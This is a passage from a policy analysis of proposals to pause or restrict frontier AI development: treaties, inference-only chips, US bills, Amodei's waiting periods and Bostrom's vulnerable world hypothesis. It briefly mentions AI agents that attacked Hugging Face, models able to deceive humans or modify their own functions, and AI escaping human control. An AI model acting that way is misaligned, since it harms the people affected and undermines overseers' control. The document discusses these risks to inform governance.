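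Researchers at RAND and elsewhere mainly object that sabotage is a much less reliable threat than nuclear retaliation. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can respond after it happens. Under Hendrycks's proposal, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, using whatever its spies can learn about a training run. If it acts too early, it may start a war over an ordinary commercial project. The rival may also have copies of its model weights elsewhere, in which case the attack only delays it.

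Deterrence also requires that a state lose something when its attempt fails. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone is worth 5. If rivals stopped half of all attempts but did no other damage, trying would still be worth 2.5 on average. If a failed attempt also left the state with equipment losses worth 3, sabotage would have to succeed more than 62.5 per cent of the time to make racing unattractive. The threat of sabotage could also make an agreement harder, because a government that feared attack would have a reason to hide its data centres or put them underground.

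In November 2026, Hendrycks went further and called for a pause in frontier training, according to Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026). Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied on the panel that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

### A draft international agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail what states could agree to. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and includes Barnett, who wrote about the closing window for restraint. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades.

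Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China through an executive council that other powerful states could join. They want nearly every country to take part because they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China paused.

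The first part of the draft limits the compute that developers may use for training:

- Above 10^24 floating-point operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10^22, developers may do as they like.

By Sacks's figure, the upper limit is about a thousandth of the compute used for today's leading models. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the limit. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train new ones with that much compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

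Under the second part, states would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed in a low-precision format would pass the lower compute limit in about a week but take about two years to reach the upper one. A small group that obeyed the chip rule could therefore break the approval rule quite easily but would struggle to train anything close to the frontier.

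At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, to check whether their owners were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of this checking. To find hidden chips, states would combine company records, electricity data, spying, whistleblowers' tips and short-notice inspections. America and China could also each gather their own evidence, so neither would have to rely on an international body.

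The third part restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine the compute limits. States would forbid research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect, and inspectors would interview researchers to check. This resembles Joy's proposal to limit the pursuit of knowledge and would be just as hard to police.

Under the draft, countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Members could also impose sanctions and visa bans and, if a country still tried to build superintelligence, sabotage the project as a last resort. But a rule that most states had accepted beforehand would be a clearer basis for sabotage than a rival's private suspicion.

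Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, would hurt financial markets, and could leak secrets to inspectors. They think it would work technically if states adopted it today, but that the political will is missing.

### Chips that cannot train

A more recent proposal would build the pause into the hardware. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested halting the training of frontier models for about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus.

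Training a model involves repeatedly measuring its errors and adjusting its weights. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change them. Manufacturers could therefore make chips that are fast at inference but nearly useless for training. They might leave out operations that training needs, or build an approved model's weights permanently into the circuits. Under the plan, factories would switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, while states monitored and gradually retired the existing chips.

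The plan relies on the fact that few companies can make advanced chips. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, notes that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing them. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from one German firm. China has tried to build the whole supply chain itself, but Fithian thinks it is still some way off.

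Cheating on the necessary scale would also be hard at first. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its leading model. A cheater would have to take over that many chips and convince inspectors for months that it was using them for something else.

The public would lose less under this plan than under a ban on AI, since people and businesses could keep using today's models, and more cheaply as the new chips improved. The plan would not have to stop all research either. The article suggests international centres where scientists could train models openly on declared projects. But the companies whose models were already approved could become protected monopolies, which the article admits would require regulation.

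An inference-only chip could also help with training indirectly. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Inference-only chips could produce the attempts while the remaining training chips adjusted the weights. A pause in training would also leave existing models in use, and these can cause harm while running, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

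### Existing chips, better algorithms and secret sites

Both plans depend on finding most of the chips that already exist. Fithian thinks this is feasible because advanced chips are expensive, and American businesses report them to the tax authorities to claim deductions. Tax records work well for finding the chips of law-abiding companies, but poorly for finding those owned by governments or smuggled into China. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and a census found 95 per cent of them, the missing 500,000 would be five times as many as Astra needed, though a cheat would still have to bring enough of them together.

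States could start improving their records now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks on where exported chips are, who controls them and what they do, all of which could be in place within about a year. Avellar and Grunewald designed the checks to enforce American export controls, but think the same checks could also help monitor an international agreement. The checks would not cover chips that China makes for itself or chips that never leave the United States.

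Better algorithms are a more serious threat to a ten-year pause. Suppose the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three each year, the slowest rate in the range Barnett cites. Matching Astra would then take about 400 chips after five years and about two after ten. If the compute needed halved only every two years, it would still take about 3,000 chips after ten years. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers test new methods by training models. The hardwired plan, as reported, depends heavily on this slowdown, and its supporters say the length of the pause would depend on how fast algorithms improve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft tries to force a slowdown by restricting research, but those restrictions are the hardest part of the draft to check.

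Algorithms also affect how easily a state could hide a secret site, because they determine how many chips it needs. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips draws more than 100 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes, but one with 400 chips could fit inside an office building. The hardwired plan would reduce the supply of chips for such a site, and the institute's draft would provide for direct searches for them. States would probably need to do both.

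An agreement to pause could become unstable even without a breakthrough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that a pause holds only while each side has time to respond to a secret advance, and that growing compute shortens this time even if both sides comply. Suppose a state that cheated at the start of a pause would need two years to overtake the frozen frontier. If its computing power doubles every year, it would need about six months if it began cheating two years into the pause, and about three months if it began after three years. If the other side takes six months to notice and respond, the agreement becomes unsafe after two years. Halting production of training chips would greatly slow this process, which is a strong reason to include a halt in the agreement.

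How long inspectors have to catch a cheater also depends on how capable AI already is when the pause starts. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, observes that AI models now speed up the development of their successors, so each step towards dangerous capabilities takes less time than the one before. Pausing earlier therefore gives inspectors more time. This supports a low compute limit like the institute's, and counts against plans to stop only once AI matches the best human experts. Existing models would still help a cheater, however low the limit was.

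A country that slows down alone could make things worse. In one version of the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, domestic rules make the leading country less likely to cause a catastrophe but make a catastrophe more likely overall, because a less careful rival keeps racing. This doesn't rule out domestic rules, but a government should consider how its rivals will respond before adopting them.

### Talks between the United States and China

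The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed AI again in 2026, though not to negotiate a pause, during trade consultations shortly before Xi visited Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the Washington summit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The Americans called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese called them an AI dialogue, but the two terms now mean the same thing in official American usage.

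Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted the two sides to avoid misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

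These are modest steps. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes possible agreements that Amodei ranked by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and a still harder one would set a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Trump and Xi's agreements so far are near the easy end. An incident channel could still be useful later, because a state that suspected cheating could use it to ask about it before retaliating.

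Neither Trump nor Xi has shown much interest in the harder agreements. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and said that America would oppose "any form of globalist regulation". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's calls for international cooperation, but Xi has mostly asked for wider access to AI, including through open-source models. Publishing the weights of capable models would make a later pause much harder to enforce.

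The United States and China also still disagree about American restrictions on advanced AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The restrictions would help to enforce a pause because they limit China's computing power. But they also give China a reason to build its own supply chain, which the hardwired plan would have less control over. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

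Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making superintelligence very safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. He wants America to pause AI research and development as soon as possible without waiting for China to agree, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, America would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

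In a stag hunt, an American pause could work well, because a government that gives up part of its lead is more believable than one that only promises to wait. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would use the time to catch up. America could find out which game it was in at fairly little risk by pausing for less than the length of its lead. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, such a pause would give the two governments about six months to agree on inspections. Washington and Moscow took longer than that to negotiate most of their nuclear arms treaties.

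## National laws that ban, license or slow development

A government can restrict AI through its own laws without waiting for a treaty. The main proposals in the United States are a permanent ban on superintelligence, a ban that lasts until scientists agree it is safe to proceed, and a permit system that would let development continue at a limited speed. Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

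| | Sanders–Casar bill | Statement on Superintelligence | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI that outperforms people in most fields or could disempower humanity | Developing superintelligence | Training or using a frontier model |
| Who decides | A new federal department | Scientists and the public | A government agency or licensed testers |
| What a developer risks | Prison for individuals, forced dissolution for companies | Not specified | An order blocking training or release |
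| How it ends | Congress repeals it | Scientists agree and the public accepts | No end date, but each model can qualify |

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written safety rules.

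Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. Sacks, who criticised the same threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, says leading models use a hundred times as much. According to Roll Call, after the pause developers would have to submit their plans before starting on a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. For most advanced AI, the bill would therefore impose a moratorium and then a licensing system.

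Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. Prison is probably the better deterrent, because officials might hesitate to dissolve a company whose models thousands of businesses rely on. Dissolving a company would also leave its model weights behind, so the department would have to find and destroy every copy.

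The pause could easily last for years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau opened a year later and did not issue its main mortgage rules until January 2013. The president would have a lot of influence over the timing because the new department would be part of the executive branch. A president could have officials write weak rules within months to end the pause, or leave the rules unwritten to keep AI stopped.

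Casar argues that no other industry sets limits according to its own tolerance for risk. In September the sponsors also complained, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), that AI companies had promised to stop if safety fell behind but had taken no meaningful steps to keep that promise. The complaint was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had halted some training for two weeks in August, but a company can end a voluntary halt whenever it likes.

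Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, saying a "more measured approach" was necessary.

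The sponsors have published the bill's text. Landes reports that it is numbered S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and that both versions were still in committee after the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. They may then get a hearing more easily, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

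### Defining superintelligence in law

The sponsors have described the ban in different ways. Their first summary covers any AI system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. By 23 September, their press release (reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*) described an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

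A system that only matches people is well below what most writers call superintelligence and closer to artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that can reason roughly as well as a human. The summary also doesn't specify which humans it means. Chatbots already write, translate and program better than the average adult, so a prosecutor could argue that they match human performance across a broad range of tasks. That argument is much weaker if the comparison is with the best specialist in each field.

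The September wording is better but still broad. If a court counted 100 fields of mental work, an AI slightly better than a typical person in 51 of them would be illegal, even if professionals in every field could outperform it. Sanders and Casar might reasonably want such a low threshold, since a ban has to stop developers some way short of building a dangerous system. But voters who support a ban on superintelligence may not realise that this wording could also forbid a fairly ordinary digital assistant.

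The wording about modification could also make a model legal in January and illegal in June because somebody had published a better way to modify it. Developers often improve a finished model by giving it new tools or a little more training, and outsiders do the same when they have the weights. A law that can send an engineer to prison for 20 years needs a clearer test. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague to give people fair warning, as the Supreme Court did to part of a federal sentencing law in 2015.

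Regulators also can't safely test whether an AI could disempower humanity, so they have to look for warning signs. The bill forbids systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call reports include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Regulators can test for these, but even a model that bluffs at poker deceives humans in some sense. The department would have to decide how much deception is too much, which would give its officials considerable power over what the ban covers.

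Compute is much easier to measure, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. But better algorithms would weaken a compute limit, as they would in a treaty. Even at the slowest rate of improvement in Barnett's range, in a little over four years a developer could match today's leading models with 10^25 operations. The pause would then no longer cover models as capable as the ones that prompted it. A sensible law would probably use compute to decide which models officials examine, and tests of ability to decide which models to forbid.

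### A prohibition until scientists agree

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until there is strong public buy-in and a broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. Its target is narrower than the Sanders–Casar bill's, because the accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

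The statement is a few dozen words long and isn't a draft law, so it doesn't name anyone to certify the consensus. Congress could assign that job to a national academy, a new international panel or a regulator's advisory board. It could also survey researchers, but would then have to decide whom to include. Employees of AI companies know the most capable systems best, but many own shares that would rise in value if the prohibition ended.

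How long the prohibition lasts also depends on how many scientists must agree. If 90 per cent had to, just over a tenth of them could keep the prohibition in place indefinitely, whereas a 60 per cent threshold would let developers go ahead while four in ten scientists doubted that it was safe. Scientists would also need to know whether "safely" meant a one per cent risk of disaster or one in a million.

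Consensus can take decades even when the evidence is good. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990 and called human influence on warming "unequivocal" in 2021. Climate scientists could measure the warming, but under a prohibition nobody could study a superintelligence, so scientists would have to judge from weaker systems. They might become more confident if they repeatedly and correctly predicted how each new model would behave before anyone trained it, but they could still be wrong about superintelligence.

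The public might also oppose ending the prohibition after scientists agreed to it. The Pew Research Center found in 2015 that 88 per cent of the American scientists it surveyed thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of the public. The public has a good claim to a say in a decision that could kill everyone, but requiring both scientific consensus and public support makes the prohibition more likely to be permanent.

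A legislature would also have to choose how the prohibition is lifted. If it ended automatically once an official certified the consensus, a president who wanted superintelligence could appoint someone willing to certify it. If Congress had to vote again, the conditional prohibition would be legally almost the same as an unconditional ban, which Congress can also repeal whenever scientists and voters change their minds. The conditions would still affect the politics, because legislators who had voted for them would find them hard to ignore later.

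### Amodei's permits

Amodei has not always wanted a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the slowdown proposals of 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying those weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

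His September plan began with evaluators inside each company, followed by agreement among democratic countries and their companies, and then by talks with authoritarian governments. Since laws take time, he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime. By 30 November he was asking Congress for a law with five parts, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
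2. The government or licensed testers would examine the models and could block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Regulators would set thresholds of capability and block models that passed them without matching gains in safety and security.

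Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards, so that states could go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law.

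Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping AI development altogether: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. The first is a reason only against stopping unilaterally, so Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei had said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, but an indefinite pause would go further than slowing down.

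The benefits of AI justify resuming development eventually, though not necessarily soon. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so a one-year pause would do significant harm by delaying the cures but would not forfeit them. His case depends mostly on the belief that developers can make AI safe, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this. Amodei also claims that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, which suggests that the risk at the current pace is not small.

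### What a waiting period would do

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it is meant to stop AI research from speeding itself up out of control. There is some evidence that AI research has begun to speed itself up. METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November that its models were improving about twice as fast as before (with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times). They thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused about 80 per cent of the increase. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which recounts these findings, notes that they concern well-specified tasks and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

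Suppose a developer can build its next model in 120 days with the newest model's help, or in 240 days with the previous one's. If it has to wait 60 days before using the newest model, it can work at half speed with the previous one in the meantime. The next model then takes 150 days, a delay of only 30 days. The table also shows what happens if AI gets four times as fast at research.

| Time to build the next model with the newest model's help | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
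|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 127 days | 150 days | 165 days |
| 30 days | 37 days | 60 days | 60 days |

As research gets faster, the wait has a bigger proportional effect, which is what Amodei wants. But it can never make development slower than it would be with the previous model alone. In the second row, a 90-day wait delays development no more than a 60-day one, because the previous model finishes the work in 60 days. To slow development further, a regulator would have to restrict older models too, or block the next training run.

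Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself, exempting safety and security work. In the example, this lengthens a 120-day project by 6 per cent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and that the essay doesn't name anyone to check whether the company observes the wait.

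Outsiders can't easily check the six-week training delay either, because only Anthropic knew the original date. But the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. The company says it used the time to move staff to security work and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. An embedded evaluator with access to the training schedule could check future delays much better.

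### Critics who want more and critics who want less

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the proposed waits are too short. Common Dreams quotes him as saying, "Nothing he [Amodei] proposes would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating." The example above partly supports him, because even with a 90-day wait the developer builds its next model in 165 days, down from 240. His criticism is less fair to Amodei's fifth principle, which would let a regulator stop a model altogether, though its effect would depend heavily on where the regulator set the thresholds.

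Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators could set good tests for a licence. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so companies could continue dangerous development with government approval. Casar and Andrea Miotti of ControlAI conclude that governments should ban the most powerful systems instead of judging them one at a time. A ban also needs tests, because someone has to decide which systems are powerful enough to be illegal, but it has the advantage of letting officials stop developers earlier and allow a wide margin for error.

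Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but worries that developers could comply without becoming safer. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law but uses another, and that AI companies have not given their embedded evaluators all the access they promised. Evaluators also need to report to someone who can act on their findings, which is a good reason to attach the scheme to a regulator.

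Anthropic's own lobbying is another reason for doubt. According to Tech Trenches, the company's leaked October draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation. An earlier Anthropic framework, however, included authority to block risky models and would have overridden state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

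Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Amodei's essay very good but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong bills. He suggested that someone write the law Amodei describes and ask Anthropic to support it. This would be a fair test of his prediction, and the new Congress could easily run it.

Other critics object to the power Amodei would give officials. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the regulators who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg had responded to the September essay by telling AI companies to police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel. Under Amodei's plan, states could write their own rules and people could still sue, but these checks mostly restrain a regulator that is too lenient. They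 would do little for a developer whose model the regulator had blocked for a bad reason.

Freedom Bunker also objects that the law would bind only American companies. If Chinese developers could build each new model in 120 days, American developers subject to the proposed wait would lose 30 to 45 days with every model. A six-month lead would then last about 22 to 30 months. Amodei thinks that tighter controls on chip exports would slow China down, which might preserve the lead for longer. The wait would still be hard to defend if China began to catch up, so Congress might want to review it every year.

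Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, take a more moderate position in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They want the government to prepare now for a possible slowdown, using measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. Risk assessments and embedded evaluators arguably meet that standard, but a mandatory wait would delay useful models even if they were safe.

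### Stopping new data centres

Sanders had earlier tried to slow AI by restricting one of its inputs, data centres. The U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which he introduced in March, would stop their construction until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI's dangers. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined him in announcing the bill, which went to the Commerce Committee.

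A halt to data centre construction is easy to enforce because a large building site that needs a grid connection is hard to hide. It also doesn't require a definition of superintelligence. But it would affect AI that designs medicines as much as AI that might escape human control, and it would give companies that already have large data centres an advantage over newcomers.

A ban on new data centres would only partly slow AI, because algorithms would keep improving. Suppose that a developer's computing power normally doubles every year, while better algorithms make each chip three times as effective. The developer's effective computing power then grows sixfold a year. Without new data centres it would still grow threefold, so progress that would have taken two years would take a little over three. Developers could also build abroad, unless American rules on chip exports prevented it.

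Landes reports that about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in the midterms led to restrictions, mostly because voters worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. These votes could help a national moratorium pass, but they are weak evidence that people want to slow AI research.

### One model under each law

Suppose an American developer trains a model with 10^27 operations and finds that it can do most of the work of an AI researcher, though it is mediocre at many other jobs. The developer wants to run thousands of copies to design a successor. Under current federal law, the developer may start immediately. A licence required only before public release, as in Schiff's MONITOR Act, would not prevent this internal use either.

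Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the training would have been illegal if the pause had begun first. If the pause began after training, the model might not count as superintelligence, because it doesn't exceed people in most fields. But Casar has said the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The department would therefore probably forbid the plan and order the developer to remove the ability. This could be difficult to do without damaging the model, since much of AI research is programming and mathematics. After the pause, the developer would need approval to release the model and would have to submit a plan before starting work on the successor.

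A law based on the *Statement on Superintelligence* would let the developer keep and sell the model, because it does not outperform all humans at nearly everything. The developer could not use it to build superintelligence. But if each successor were only slightly better than the last, the developer could claim at every step that superintelligence was still some way off. To prevent this, legislators would have to ban some systems that were not yet superintelligent, and would then face the same problem of definition as Sanders and Casar.

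Under Amodei's principles, the developer would have assessed the risks before training and would assess them again before using the model internally. Testers could then block internal use. If they didn't, the developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve its successor, and evaluators inside the company could check that it waited. It could then proceed if its safety measures met the threshold for the model's abilities. Under Anthropic's voluntary rule, the developer could start using the model to improve its successor on the fifteenth day.

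The data-centre moratorium would not restrict the model. The developer could run it immediately on the chips it already had, and would have more reason to do so, because a model that finds better algorithms is one of the few ways to keep improving its AI without building more data centres.

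## State ownership, surveillance and concentrated power

The American bills either leave advanced AI with private companies or forbid them from building it. A government could also build superintelligence itself, or watch people closely enough to be sure nobody else does. Some people think these forms of control would be more dangerous than the technology.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

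In his main example, "easy nukes", Bostrom imagines that a nuclear bomb needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the American government had closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Trying to confiscate all glass and batteries would have wrecked the economy and still missed some. Sooner or later people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or from curiosity. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and Bostrom thinks this was simply luck.

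Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

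Easy nukes are only one kind of vulnerability. A new weapon might give an advantage to whichever state struck first, a profitable activity might ruin the world if billions of people did it, or an experiment might go wrong unexpectedly. Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence in the same category as the first-strike weapon, because a developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone less careful.

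His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Technological development will continue.
2. It will eventually produce a black ball.
3. Some people or states will use it.
4. Secrecy, deterrence and control of materials will not stop all of them.
5. Only two things offer general protection: policing that can stop almost any dangerous act in advance, and global governance that can make every state comply.

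Bostrom imagines such policing with everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software would scan the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer could send police or a drone. Bostrom estimates that watching the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

He does not recommend building this system. He treats the hypothesis as an open question and deliberately says little about the drawbacks of surveillance and global government. But he thinks the hypothesis gives people a reason to want both, and a stronger one the more likely it is to be true.

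### How good the argument is

Few people would dispute that technology will keep developing. The second premise is harder to judge, because nobody has drawn a black ball yet. If people have made 1,000 major inventions without drawing one, and began with no idea what share of the balls was black, a standard rule of probability gives about a 50 per cent chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000. The rule assumes that new inventions are no more dangerous than old ones, which may be too optimistic, but it also ignores what scientists know about particular technologies. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to anything like easy nukes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

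On the third premise, Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million might use such a weapon whatever the punishment. That would be over 8,000 people today. But very few of them could do it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, yet the anthrax it released in 1993 came from a harmless vaccine strain, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed just over a dozen people. An AI model that could guide such a group through the work would remove much of this protection.

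The fourth premise is currently the weakest when applied to superintelligence. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that inspectors can watch data centres instead of people. Bostrom accepts that narrow measures can work in other fields too. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, for example, so nobody else would need a machine to make it. Universal surveillance would become necessary only if a small group could train a dangerous model on ordinary computers. Better algorithms may make that possible, so supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence should consider whether they would accept the surveillance it might eventually require.

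Surveillance on that scale would also accuse many innocent people. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass murder, and that a system catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To reach even that ratio, the system would have to make a tenth as many false accusations.

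Making citizens wear cameras around their necks would not restrain governments either, so it would do little to prevent superintelligence if states are among the likeliest builders. Bostrom admits that better domestic surveillance could make conflict between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

Bostrom argues that waiting for a clear danger before building a surveillance system may leave too little time, since the system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days. He therefore considers building it early and leaving most of it switched off, though he concedes that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests that several independent parties should have to agree before anyone could use it, and that it should reveal only the information needed for a particular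 decision.

### The totalitarian threat

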